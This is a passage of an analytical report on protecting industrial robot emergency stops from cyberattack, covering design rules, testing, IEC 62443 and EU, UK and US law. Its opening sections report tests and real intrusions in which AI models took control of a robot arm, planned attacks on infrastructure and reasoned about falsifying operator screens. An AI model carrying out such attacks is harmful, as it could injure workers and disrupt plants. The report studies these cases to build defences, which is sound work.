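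In a separate test, an AI agent gained administrator rights, mapped the robot arm's protective zones and movement limits, and moved the arm, all within minutes, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). This is evidence that an agent can take over a robot's commands. Knowing the limits would help an attacker change them, but the agent is reported only to have moved the arm in a controlled way, not to have changed the limits or disabled a stop.

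Another test came closer to the deception used in Stuxnet. A model changed what the operators' screens showed and found a gateway with open connections to fourteen industrial devices. It concluded that it could send commands to the controllers and "make the operator screens lie". Eurasia Review cautions that the model inferred this capability. Nobody tested whether false readings would deceive a real operator.

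Firewalls and separated networks slowed the models or blocked some actions, one controller at first refused a stop command, and a local control setting prevented a remote motor start in one run. But the models often found another way, mostly by using default passwords and the devices' own communication methods. A skilled engineer could have done the same, so the main change was that attacks became faster and needed less expertise, though a model still cannot rewire a relay over a network.

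People approved every use of a vulnerability and every action that could have a physical effect, so the tests don't show what the models would have done alone. The approvals may have caused delays that a real attacker wouldn't face, but they could also have prevented mistakes that would have ended the attack or revealed it. The models are unnamed, and InfoCom reports that Booz Allen describes the results as preliminary and says the effects in a real plant would depend on its engineered safeguards.

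Booz Allen also chose the objectives and the equipment, and it has a commercial interest in the threat, having announced a product to defend against AI attackers a month earlier (Booz Allen, 2026). This is no reason to dismiss the tests, but nobody outside the company has repeated them, and Eurasia Review rightly asks for independent replication.

Other tests support parts of the result but don't replicate it. The security company Frenos tested ten AI models on planning attacks against water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* gives success rates of 89.5% to 92.9% for the three best commercial models. The best model with openly available weights reached 36.2%. But Frenos supplied the information about the targets, and the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have. Plausible attack plans are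 also much weaker evidence than an attack that makes a robot arm move.

A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute gives a better idea of how much good security matters. The institute built a well-protected copy of a company's office network, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, far longer than the 16 minutes in Booz Allen's laboratory, but still cost only $168 a run.

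The two times aren't directly comparable, because the networks and goals were different. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error made the attack easier. The network also contained no industrial equipment. Even so, the longer time, fifteen hours, would give a factory's security team a chance to notice an intruder, provided someone is watching at night.

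Attackers have begun to use AI in real intrusions. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes how the industrial security company Dragos analysed intrusions at Mexican government organisations in 2025 and 2026. The attackers used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, and Claude identified a system linked to a water utility's operations as a valuable target. The attackers tried and failed to reach those operations, and Dragos found no evidence that they had compromised the control systems. Dragos also found that the attackers used known methods faster, but it found no new kind of attack on industrial equipment.

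### How often attacks do physical damage

Cyberattacks with physical effects are still rare. Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells protection against such attacks, counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. The count covers all kinds of industry, so it can't be used to work out a rate for robots, and it probably misses attacks that victims kept secret or mistook for faults.

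More recent cases show the physical effects an attack can have. According to Help Net Security's October report, attacks disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states over six months, causing flooding and loss of pressure. Another attack shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI. Yeni Şafak reports that hackers in France manipulated supermarket refrigeration to spoil food and start fires.

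Most criminals have little to gain from injuring factory workers. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that organised groups want money and that hurting people is bad for their business. A group that only wants to stop production and demand a ransom could still hurt someone, for example by shutting down a robot that needs power to hold its load. Dragos has seen several groups move from exploring industrial networks to learning how to disrupt the processes those networks control.

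This evidence doesn't show whether an attack on an industrial robot has ever injured anyone, because the robot cases are demonstrations and a disclosed flaw, not accident investigations. Accident records may not help much either, since written descriptions like those Layne searched would mention an attack only if the writer knew about it. Shah notes that it is hard to tell whether a sudden movement came from a failure in the robot or from human interference, and wants robots to keep logs that an attacker can't alter. Without such logs, an investigator could easily mistake an attack for a faulty joint.

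## Keeping an override working under attack

A worker who sees a robot arm swing the wrong way can't tell whether a joint has failed or an attacker has taken over, and the override has to work in both cases. It must bring the robot to its safe state even when an attacker controls both the robot controller and the plant network.

A performance level covers only chance failures, so it doesn't show that an override will work under attack. The robot must reach its safe state within a set time after someone uses the override, whatever commands the robot controller sends and whatever messages the network delivers or loses. Nobody can test every possible command, so the designer has to build an override that neither the robot controller nor the network can affect.

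### Design rules

The stop signal must not pass through the robot controller or the plant network. The button's wires should go to the safety controller or to relays, which cut power to the motors.

In a category 1 stop, the arm keeps its power while it brakes, so a compromised robot controller could accelerate it instead. Suppose an arm is moving at 2 metres per second, and the safety controller leaves the braking to the robot controller and cuts the power after half a second. If the robot controller accelerated the arm at 5 metres per second squared, then by the time the power went off, the arm would have travelled 1.6 metres and reached 4.5 metres per second, with five times its original kinetic energy. If the safety controller monitors the speed and cuts the power after 0.05 seconds of wrong movement, the arm travels only 11 centimetres and reaches 2.25 metres per second before the power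 goes off.

Safety settings should change only when someone is physically at the robot. A key switch in the cabinet can electrically block network messages from altering the settings while the key is turned to "run". At the plant that the Triton malware hit, someone had left the key in the position that allowed changes. The safety controller should therefore keep the robot stopped until someone turns the key back to "run".

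ANSI notes that access codes may replace the key-operated switch that selects a robot's operating mode. A key is better for safety settings because a remote attacker can steal and use a code but can't turn a key. An attacker inside the building could instead use exposed network or USB ports, which Zhu and colleagues often found on robots. These ports are especially risky on mobile robots that travel through poorly supervised areas.

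The safety controller should also check who produced its software and settings. The producer uses a secret key to calculate a code, called a digital signature, from each file. The controller checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the file since it was signed. A valid signature shows that the file came from the holder of the secret key, but not that the program is safe.

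If the safety controller gets the arm's position from the robot controller, an attacker who has compromised the robot controller can make a moving arm appear to be standing still. The safety controller therefore needs its own sensors, wired directly to it.

Investigators need a record that the attacker can't alter. Each entry can include a code calculated from the previous entry, so altering an entry creates a mismatch with the code in the next one. An attacker who controls the recorder could recalculate all the codes, so the recorder should regularly send its latest code to a separate device that can add entries but not change old ones. Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*, warn that logging can itself slow or even block critical functions. The safety controller could therefore record only stops,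 resets, mode changes and changes to settings.

After a suspected attack, nobody should restart the robot until someone has compared its safety program and settings with an approved copy kept offline. An altered controller could falsely report that its settings are correct, so the check needs an independent tool. If none is available, a technician should replace or completely reload the controller.

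### Zones, conduits and security levels

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from an automation industry alliance, explains how the series divides a plant into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of assets that share a relevant trait, such as risk, function or location. A conduit is a group of communication channels that connect zones and share security requirements. This division can limit how far an attack spreads.

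IEC (2020) summarises the procedure in Part 3-2 of the series. The people responsible define the system, divide it into zones and conduits, assess the risk to each, set its target security level, and document the requirements. Safety equipment, wireless devices, temporarily connected devices and devices connected through outside networks should each be separated from the rest.

The four security levels describe the attacker that a zone or conduit should resist:

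| Security level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violation | – | – | – |
| 2 | Simple | Low | General | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control | High |

Unlike performance levels, security levels don't correspond to failure rates. ISAGCA distinguishes the target level from the level a product can provide and the level a finished plant achieves. A safety controller capable of level 3 may provide much less protection if nobody changes its default password.

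AI makes the levels harder to apply because levels 2 and 3 differ partly in how much the attacker knows about industrial control, and Booz Allen's tests suggest that an AI model could supply much of this knowledge. A company that chose level 2 because it expected only unskilled attackers should reconsider that choice.

### A robot cell with a remote maintenance link

Suppose a palletising cell has a link that lets the robot's manufacturer diagnose faults. The integrator might divide the installation as follows, with illustrative target levels.

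| Zone | Contents | What it accepts from outside | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety controller, scanner, gate switch, stop buttons | No changes over the network | 3 |
| Robot | Robot controller and its programming screen | Approved jobs and authorised service sessions | 2 |
| Production | Scheduling computers | Orders from the office | 2 |
| Remote service | Gateway to the manufacturer | Connections from named technicians | 3 |
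| Temporary devices | Visiting technicians' laptops | Approved files after a security check | 2 |

The safety zone may send its status to the robot zone to give the task program the reason for a stop. Nothing in the robot zone can change the safety program or cancel a stop.

The remote link is normally disconnected. When the robot develops a fault, a worker checks that the cell is empty and turns a switch that connects the gateway for one hour. The remote technician logs in with a password and a second proof of identity. They can read fault records and change the task program, but only someone at the cell can reset the safety controller and start the robot.

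If the link is connected for two hours a month, an attacker with a stolen password can use it only about 0.3% of the time. The risk doesn't fall by the same proportion, because the attacker can wait for a session or enter through the manufacturer's own computers. They could then take over the robot controller and make the arm stack boxes dangerously, but opening the gate would still stop the arm.

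The technician's laptop may be the weakest point. If the same laptop programs the robot and the safety controller, it connects two zones that look separate on the drawing. An infected laptop could carry an altered safety program past the firewall. The cabinet key would not prevent this, because the technician would turn it to load the program. A laptop used only for safety controllers would reduce the risk, as would a signature check inside the controller, provided that the signing key is not stored on the laptop.

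### What the robot standards require

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 requires a cybersecurity risk assessment, a member of the standard's committee explains in *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an ELE Times article supplied by the chipmaker Analog Devices. The revision also refers to IEC TS 63074, a specification on the security of machine safety controls, which in turn relies on IEC 62443. The committee member would have preferred more emphasis on complying with IEC 62443 itself.

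ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), which covers complete robot cells, has one clause on cybersecurity (5.2.16) and another on the cybersecurity information in the instruction handbook (7.5.23). Other clauses cover setting safety parameters, local and remote control, and remote interventions. Its normative references, the documents that contain some of its binding requirements, include neither IEC 62443 nor IEC TS 63074, so an integrator shouldn't assume that a cell that meets ISO 10218 also meets either of them.

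ISO added the requirements only "to the extent that it applies", a phrase that ANSI links to robot safety in Part 1, so they probably don't cover the theft of production data. Part 1, including these requirements, doesn't apply to older robots. A technical report with more guidance on using Part 2 is still under development (ISO, 2026).

The revision also introduced requirements for sending safety data over a network. These focus on the "black channel" approach, in which the devices at each end don't rely on the network between them. The devices typically number their messages, add checksums and stop the robot if messages arrive late. These measures protect against accidental errors, but an attacker may be able to calculate a correct checksum for a false message. Messages that could weaken a safety function therefore also need authentication.

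IEC TS 63074 applies the general ideas of IEC 62443 to the controls that carry out a machine's safety functions. The 2023 edition added a chapter on machinery that covers multi-factor authentication, network architecture, portable devices, wireless communication, remote access and attacks through a direct physical connection (IEC, 2023). It also covers checking and maintaining security measures, and gives examples of the information that device suppliers, manufacturers, integrators and users should exchange.

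This exchange matters for the palletising cell because the integrator may not know which network services the safety controller needs, and the controller's supplier doesn't know who will connect to the cell. The specification excludes deliberate rewiring, component swaps and physical bypasses, so locks and site security have to protect against those. It also excludes attacks that affect only productivity or quality, and the design of the individual safety devices.

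Meeting these requirements takes continuing work. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024) predicts that small and medium-sized robot suppliers won't manage continuous security maintenance themselves and will turn to service providers or shared platforms. The prediction is plausible, though KEBA has an interest in it because it sells such a platform. A specialist may fix flaws faster, but a flaw in a shared platform could affect many makes of robot at once.

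### Conflicts between safety and security

A password protects a robot from strangers but can delay an emergency action. If a supervisor takes 5 seconds to log in before stopping a mobile robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 7.5 metres before the supervisor can send the stop command. Gleirscher and colleagues use the term "deadly conflicts" for dangers such as an access rule that blocks data needed for safety. ISAGCA explains that under IEC 62443, access control must not prevent essential functions, which include safety functions and the operator's ability to see and control the equipment.

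The override should therefore work without a login, but restarting the robot or changing its settings should require one. Anyone nearby could then stop production out of malice, but this risk is usually worth accepting. The brake release and the gripper's manual release should also work without a password, because a rescuer may not have one.

Gleirscher and colleagues were investigating ways to identify collaborative robot users continuously, for example by the forces they apply to the arm. This would stop an unauthorised person from taking over after someone else had logged in. But identification can fail. For example, one of their industrial partners uses robots for arc welding, and the welding could disrupt wireless identification. A failed check should prevent the robot from starting new work without locking a trapped worker out of the controls that could free them.

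A remote stop can help a supervisor who is far from the robot, but its connection gives attackers another way in. The integrator can reduce this risk with a separate channel that carries only a stop command and can't reset or restart anything. An attacker might still trigger false stops or block real ones. If the robot stops whenever the link fails, an attacker can halt production by jamming the link, but if it keeps working, the supervisor may have no override when they need one.

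Whether a robot can keep running after it loses its remote link depends on what else protects people. A fenced arm with working local safeguards can continue, but a robot that relies on the remote supervisor must go to its safe state. Under IEC 62443, essential functions must continue if a firewall cuts a zone off from the rest of the plant, and flooding the network with traffic must not prevent safety functions from acting. The local stop must therefore never depend on the remote one.

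After a security update, engineers may need to repeat the safety validation, the tests that show that safety functions work as intended. Gleirscher and colleagues observe that security patches are commonplace but engineers rarely consider their effects on safety. A supplier may provide only a finished program, so the integrator can't inspect what changed. If an update makes a light curtain's stop function 0.1 seconds slower, the formula in ISO 13855 requires another 160 millimetres between the curtain and the hazard to protect a person walking towards it. A curtain left in its original position could then be too close to the robot arm.

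Separate controllers make this conflict easier to manage. A technician can update the robot controller without changing the safety program, then check the connections between the two controllers and measure the stopping time again. An update to the safety controller needs more extensive tests, which is another reason to keep its program small.

Some plants can't stop production to install an update when a security flaw becomes public, and sometimes no update exists yet. ISAGCA notes that control systems can outlast their suppliers' support, so owners may need other protections. The owner could disconnect the remote link, switch off the affected service or isolate the robot from the plant network until the next planned shutdown.

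Gleirscher and colleagues warn that organisations are rarely equipped to make such decisions quickly, so the employer should set the rules in advance. If a flaw affects only the robot controller, a fenced robot might continue to work in isolation. If the flaw could let an attacker alter the safety controller, and isolation would not prevent this, the robot should stop until someone fixes the flaw. The response must also suit the job, because security software that shuts down a controller while a ladle is pouring metal could cause an accident.

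### Joint or separate assessment

The ELE Times article describes a continuing controversy over whether safety standards should cover cybersecurity. One argument for keeping the disciplines separate is that they require different expertise. Safety engineers estimate the likelihood and severity of injury, while security specialists consider threats, access and a wider range of losses, including secrets and reputation. Another is that threats may change every week, and a fully joint assessment would have to change with them.

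IEC TR 63069, a technical report on safety and security in industrial control, describes a division of work in which security specialists create a protected perimeter and safety engineers carry out their analysis inside it. This works well as long as the perimeter holds, but safety engineers who assume it always will may never consider what happens if an attacker takes over the robot controller.

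A joint assessment can cover faults and attacks together, so it is better at finding combinations of the two, such as a broken scanner and a false message that hides the fault. But it requires people who understand both subjects, and there may not be enough of them.

Gleirscher and colleagues describe a compromise called independent co-assurance, in which each team works separately but meets the other at agreed synchronisation points to exchange information and settle conflicts. In their example, a robot stands between a spot-welding machine and an area where it exchanges parts with an operator. If someone enters the safeguarded area during work, the welding machine switches off and the robot adjusts its speed to the person's distance. Both resume normal operation after the person has left and acknowledged a notification on the operator's screen.

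The safety and security teams could find a weakness in this arrangement at a synchronisation point. The safety team may treat the acknowledgement as evidence that a person is ready for a restart, while the security team sees only a screen with no valuable data. If a hostile controller can send the acknowledgement, the restart depends only on the sensors that detect whether the person has left. Someone standing where the sensors can't detect them would have no protection left. A button outside the cell, wired to the safety controller, would solve the problem.

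Independent co-assurance is probably the most practical choice for an ordinary robot cell. The safety and security teams should meet after listing the hazards, after drawing the zones, before the first production run and after any relevant change. Approving the design once isn't enough, because an engineer can implement a measure in a way that undermines safety or security. Gleirscher and colleagues identify problems and candidate methods but don't compare how many dangerous flaws each approach finds, so this recommendation rests mainly on reasoning.

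### Whether a hard-wired stop is enough

A hard-wired stop button is the strongest defence against remote changes to the override, but someone has to be present, know that something is wrong and press the button in time.

Suppose, using invented figures, that someone is near the robot during half of its dangerous movements, recognises the danger in half of those, and reacts in time to a fifth of the ones they recognise. Even with a perfect circuit, the button would then prevent harm in only 5% of cases (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2), because it depends on a person to press it.

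Other protections can resist remote changes and don't need a person to act. A fixed fence has no software to change, and a mechanical end stop can limit an arm's reach whatever its controller commands. The physical limits of a Class I robot work the same way. A scanner can also cut the power through a relay, although an attacker who can change the scanner's settings might shrink the area it monitors.

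ISAGCA recommends special attention to any single weakness that could compromise several layers of defence. For example, altering one program could compromise both a scanner and an emergency stop that depend on it. A better design keeps the programmable safety controller for fast automatic stops and controlled movements to a safe state, and adds a separate hard-wired stop as a backup. For a humanoid or a robot pouring metal, the backup must do more than cut the power.

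### Testing an override under attack

An ordinary test, in which someone presses the button while all the software works properly, doesn't show that the override will work under attack. The integrator should also simulate a hostile controller and network, with the robot moving slowly in an empty cell that is disconnected from the rest of the plant. The tests might include the following:

| Test | Result needed to pass |
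|---|---|
| Keep commanding movement while someone uses each override | The robot reaches its safe state in the planned time and stays there |
| Disconnect the network, then overload it | The local stops and automatic safeguards still work |
| Request a change to a safety setting with the cabinet key turned to "run" | The safety controller rejects and records the request |
| Offer a safety program with an invalid signature | The safety controller refuses to load it |
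| Give the robot controller false position data | The safety controller still enforces its limits |
| Restart with settings that differ from the approved copy | The robot stays stopped until someone corrects them |

The integrator should run the first test in every phase of the job and use the slowest result. Someone should also compare the record with what happened, including any failed attempts to change the settings.

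If a stop works in all 300 independent tests, an engineer can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time under the same conditions. This calculation doesn't apply to an attacker, who will look for a condition that the tests missed. The integrator therefore also has to inspect the wiring and network connections for any way the robot controller or network could change the stop function. Security specialists who did not design the cell should also look for one.

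A passed security test applies only to the installation as tested. IEC TS 63074 includes an annex on events that should trigger a new security risk assessment. Few people would overlook a new remote link or a newly published flaw. They could more easily miss a safety controller that a technician has plugged into a spare network socket, which takes seconds and can undo the network separation.

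## What the law requires

How much of this work is compulsory depends on where and when the manufacturer sells the robot. On 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006.

The Machinery Regulation covers new machines. A robot arm sold without a tool or a task usually counts as partly completed machinery, because it can't yet perform a specific application. The integrator who turns it into a working cell is therefore normally the legal manufacturer and must assess the risks, declare that the cell complies and attach the CE marking. An employer who builds a cell for its own use has the same duties.

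The health and safety requirements in Annex III are mandatory, but if a manufacturer can't meet an objective with the current state of the art, the machine has to come as close to it as possible. The manufacturer has to reduce risks in the same order as in ISO 12100, with warnings to users last.

Unlike Singapore's voluntary matrix, Annex III doesn't set the level of human involvement according to risk. But the European Commission does weigh the probability and severity of harm when it decides which kinds of machine need stricter checks before sale.

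### Stops and safe states

The Machinery Regulation requires almost every machine to have at least one emergency stop. The device must be easy to see, quick to reach and work in every operating mode. It must stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks and, where necessary, trigger protective movements, such as tilting a ladle back. It must stay engaged until it is reset, and resetting it must not restart the machine, only permit a restart. The emergency stop must be a backup to other safeguards and "not a substitute for them", so an integrator can't omit a necessary scanner because a supervisor has an emergency stop button.

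A machine doesn't need an emergency stop if one wouldn't reduce the risk. The manufacturer of a humanoid robot might claim this exception, since cutting the power could make the robot fall. But a button that made the robot crouch before cutting the power would reduce the risk, so the manufacturer should still have to include some kind of emergency stop.

Annex III requires that faults and errors in the control system create no hazardous situation, and that nothing prevents the machine from stopping after a stop command. A stop button that only sends a message to the planning software could hardly meet these requirements, although Annex III doesn't expressly require the emergency stop to be independent of the robot controller. The manufacturer has to turn to standards such as ISO 10218 for the wiring and the reliability level.

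The emergency-stop rules don't apply to the travel of mobile machines, which has its own braking rules. A mobile robot with an arm must therefore meet one set of rules for stopping the arm and another for stopping the wheels. Of the rules discussed here, only the braking rules require a "fully independent" control, for the driver to use if the main brake fails.

The Regulation doesn't require manufacturers to define a safe state for each phase of a job, but several of its requirements specify part of what a safe state must include. No moving part or held piece may fall, and losing power or the network connection must not create a hazard. A gripper that springs hold closed can easily meet these requirements. They are hard to meet for a two-legged robot, which falls over when its battery fails. Its manufacturer would probably have to argue that the state of the art allows nothing better and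 keep people out of the area where the robot could fall.

### Attackers and machines that learn

Where appropriate to the circumstances and risks, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. The range of foreseeable attacks changes with the technology. After Booz Allen's tests, a manufacturer would find it harder to argue that an attack by someone with an AI model and little knowledge of factories was unforeseeable.

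A section called "protection against corruption" adds more specific duties. Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them adequately against accidental or deliberate changes. The machine must be able to show which safety software it is running, and must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or settings.

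The transport robot would clearly fail these requirements because researchers could replace its safety program. But the word "adequately" leaves the method to the manufacturer, so neither a key switch in the cabinet nor a digital signature is compulsory.

The Machinery Regulation also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if the change could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A machine whose behaviour evolves must stay within its defined task and movement space.

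Machines must keep a record of interventions and safety-software versions for five years after each upload. Machines whose behaviour evolves must also keep data on the safety system's decisions for one year. These records would help an accident investigator, but the Regulation requires them only so that manufacturers can prove compliance when a national authority asks, and it gives injured workers no right to see them.

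### Supervisors of mobile robots

The Machinery Regulation describes a supervisor only for autonomous mobile machinery. Where relevant, such a robot needs a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and alerts from a distance and give a few orders, namely to stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The robot must not be able to operate when this function is inactive.

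This is a human-over-the-loop arrangement, but the supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time. The robot's control system must perform the safety functions by itself. Depending on the risk assessment, the robot must also work in an enclosed zone, detect nearby people and obstacles, or do both.

The supervisor must have a "complete and accurate view" of the robot's operation and receive a warning of any danger that requires intervention, but the Regulation doesn't limit the number of robots per supervisor or set a reaction time. A separate ergonomics requirement is that designers avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", the kind of work Bainbridge argued people can't sustain.

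One provision allows the supervisor's orders to work only when the supervisor can see the robot's working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. This makes sense for starting a robot, but the provision also covers stopping. Read literally, it means the remote stop must not work when a camera or scanner fails, which is when the supervisor may need it most. A cautious manufacturer would make the robot stop automatically if either fails.

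### Which learned systems need outside assessment

Manufacturers can assess most robots themselves, because industrial robots are not among the Regulation's special categories. A notified body, an independent testing organisation, must be involved in two cases that concern machine learning. The first is a separately sold safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. The second is a machine with such a system built in, where the notified body assesses only that system.

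Neither case applies if a learned model chooses an arm's path while a conventional safety controller limits the arm's speed and reach, but one of them may apply if a learned model recognises people in camera images and triggers the protective stop.

The word "self-evolving" in the law makes it unclear which machines need certification by a notified body. *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), an article by the law firm Gowling WLG, concludes that any machine that uses machine learning for safety functions will need it. The law's wording seems narrower, because many manufacturers freeze a trained model before installing it, and a frozen model arguably doesn't evolve.

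On the narrow reading, a frozen person detector sold separately would still belong to a second list, which includes devices that detect people. Its manufacturer could skip the notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. This may be difficult, since the main standard for safety controls has no specific requirements for AI. But if a robot manufacturer built the same detector into its own machine, neither list would seem to cover it, even though the people in front of the robot would depend on the detector just as much.

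### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret the system's output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

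Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight measures to be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. This is the closest EU law comes to tying human involvement to risk, although the article doesn't require anyone to approve each action. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This addresses part of Green's criticism of oversight policies, but the organisation doesn't have to show that those people could act in time.

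Few industrial robots would ever have come under Article 14, which covers only high-risk AI. AI in a machine is high-risk only if it is either a safety component or the product itself, and the law also requires outside assessment of that product. A model that picks castings from a bin would not normally be high-risk, even though a worker could usefully oversee it.

A learned person detector is more likely to pass the test, but it is much harder to oversee. It has to trigger the stop within about a tenth of a second, and a supervisor who overrode it could send the robot into someone. A person could still help by taking the robot out of service after noticing, over several weeks, that the detector misses kneeling people.

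### The change of July 2026

Article 14 no longer applies directly even to these detectors. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to AI in products covered by the laws in Section A. For AI in products covered by Section B, little of the Act applies beyond its classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and its closing articles, and the product's own law has to cover the rest.

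The Commission must therefore add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. It will do this through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts itself but the European Parliament or the Council can block. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, a European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) article in Social Europe, reports that the Commission has started the process, but no draft seems to have been made public by early October 2026.

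The delegated acts must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. The summary by Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists most of these but omits human oversight, which the legal text does cover. Because the acts must reflect only the "relevant" parts, the Commission has some discretion over how much of Article 14 to carry over.

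Article 26 isn't on the list. A manufacturer will therefore have to make a learned safety system that people can oversee, but unless the Commission goes further than it has to, the AI rules won't require the employer to appoint anyone capable of overseeing it. Separate EU law already requires employers to train people who use machines, but training doesn't by itself give a supervisor the authority to halt production.

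### A robot sold in 2027

| Date | What changes in the EU |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers have to report exploited security flaws and severe incidents |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive |
| 11 December 2027 | The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act begin |
| 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

Suppose a manufacturer sells a mobile robot with a learned person detector in March 2027. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation applies in full, including its rules on emergency stops, supervision and malicious attacks. A notified body has to assess the detector if its behaviour evolves. No EU law yet requires the manufacturer to carry out the AI Act's checks on the detector's training data, or to design the robot for the human oversight described in Article 14 of that Act.

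The manufacturer may choose to follow harmonised standards written for the AI Act. Under Regulation 2026/1744, a high-risk AI system that complies with them is presumed to meet the machinery requirements for such systems too, until machinery has its own AI standards. Those machinery standards do not exist yet, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out, but the existing health and safety requirements still apply in full.

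Robots already in factories are mostly unaffected. An employer who changes one takes on a manufacturer's duties only if the change is a "substantial modification". A change qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new safeguards that alter the safety control system or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Loading a new learned model that moves the same arm within the same enforced limits would probably not qualify.

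### The dispute over the change

The legislators argue that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap. A vision system that detects people, for example, could have come under both. EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for the safety component under the AI Act and the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. Regulation 2026/1744 also requires the new rules to give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

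ETUC objects that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that it is unclear how fully its safeguards will be reinstated. It accepts that standards can help during the transition but argues that they can't create a protection the law doesn't contain. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and doesn't brake, leaving no record of why. Digital-rights groups, including European Digital Rights, opposed the wider Digital Omnibus as a rollback of protections, though their main concerns were personal data and fundamental rights.

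The unions are right that the content is uncertain, and the missing duty on employers supports their concern. But Social Europe overstates the gap when it says the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. Annex III already restricts machines that learn, and from January 2027 some of them will have to record their safety decisions, which is close to what is missing in the forklift example. The regulation mainly lacks the AI Act's rules on training data, human oversight and monitoring after sale.

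The wait until August 2028 also has little to do with machinery's move to Section B. The AI Act's duties for AI in products were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, and the Regulation that moved machinery also postponed them by a year for every sector. Even if machinery had stayed in Section A, these duties would not have applied to a robot sold in March 2027.

ETUC also fears a narrower definition of "safety component". The amended definition covers components whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and the recitals exclude systems intended only for convenience, automation or better performance. ETUC's example, emergency braking on a forklift, should still qualify because it has a safety purpose.

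Software that plans a robot's path is harder to classify because its purpose is automation but its failure could hurt someone. The definition of a safety component still includes components whose failure endangers people. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that, before the July change, the Commission treated purpose and failure as separate ways to meet the definition. By that logic, software that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component because its failure could cause an explosion. Path-planning software might qualify in the same way, but it would be high-risk only if the robot also needed outside assessment, and most robots don't.

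### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, which includes most new robots. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer must assess a product's security risks and sell it with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws. The manufacturer must also fix flaws for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years. Robots often work for much longer, so five years should rarely be enough.

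The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of an attack exploiting a flaw in its robot has 24 hours to send the authorities a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A flaw like the one in PolyScope 5 would not trigger these duties unless someone exploited it.

The Act binds manufacturers, not the factories that use their products, so an employer who goes a year without installing an available update doesn't breach it.

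The Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity duties will begin almost eleven months before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act. Manufacturers wanted the machinery duties to wait for the Act. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argues that the duties are unclear, that the relevant standards aren't due until late 2026, and that companies could have to go through compliance twice. ETUC strongly opposed the postponement, and Regulation 2026/1744 didn't grant it. The complaint about standards is reasonable, but a delay would have let manufacturers sell robots for most of 2027 without any express duty to protect the robots' safety functions from attack.

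### Great Britain and the United States

Great Britain still uses the older European rules. According to the UK government's *Machinery safety legislation*, the 2008 regulations that implemented the Machinery Directive remain in force, and businesses can still sell machines that meet the Directive and bear the CE marking. The Directive's rules on emergency stops are similar to those in the newer European rules, but it has none on remote supervisors or malicious attacks.

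US law puts the main duty on the employer. The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, and industrial robots do not need federal approval before sale.

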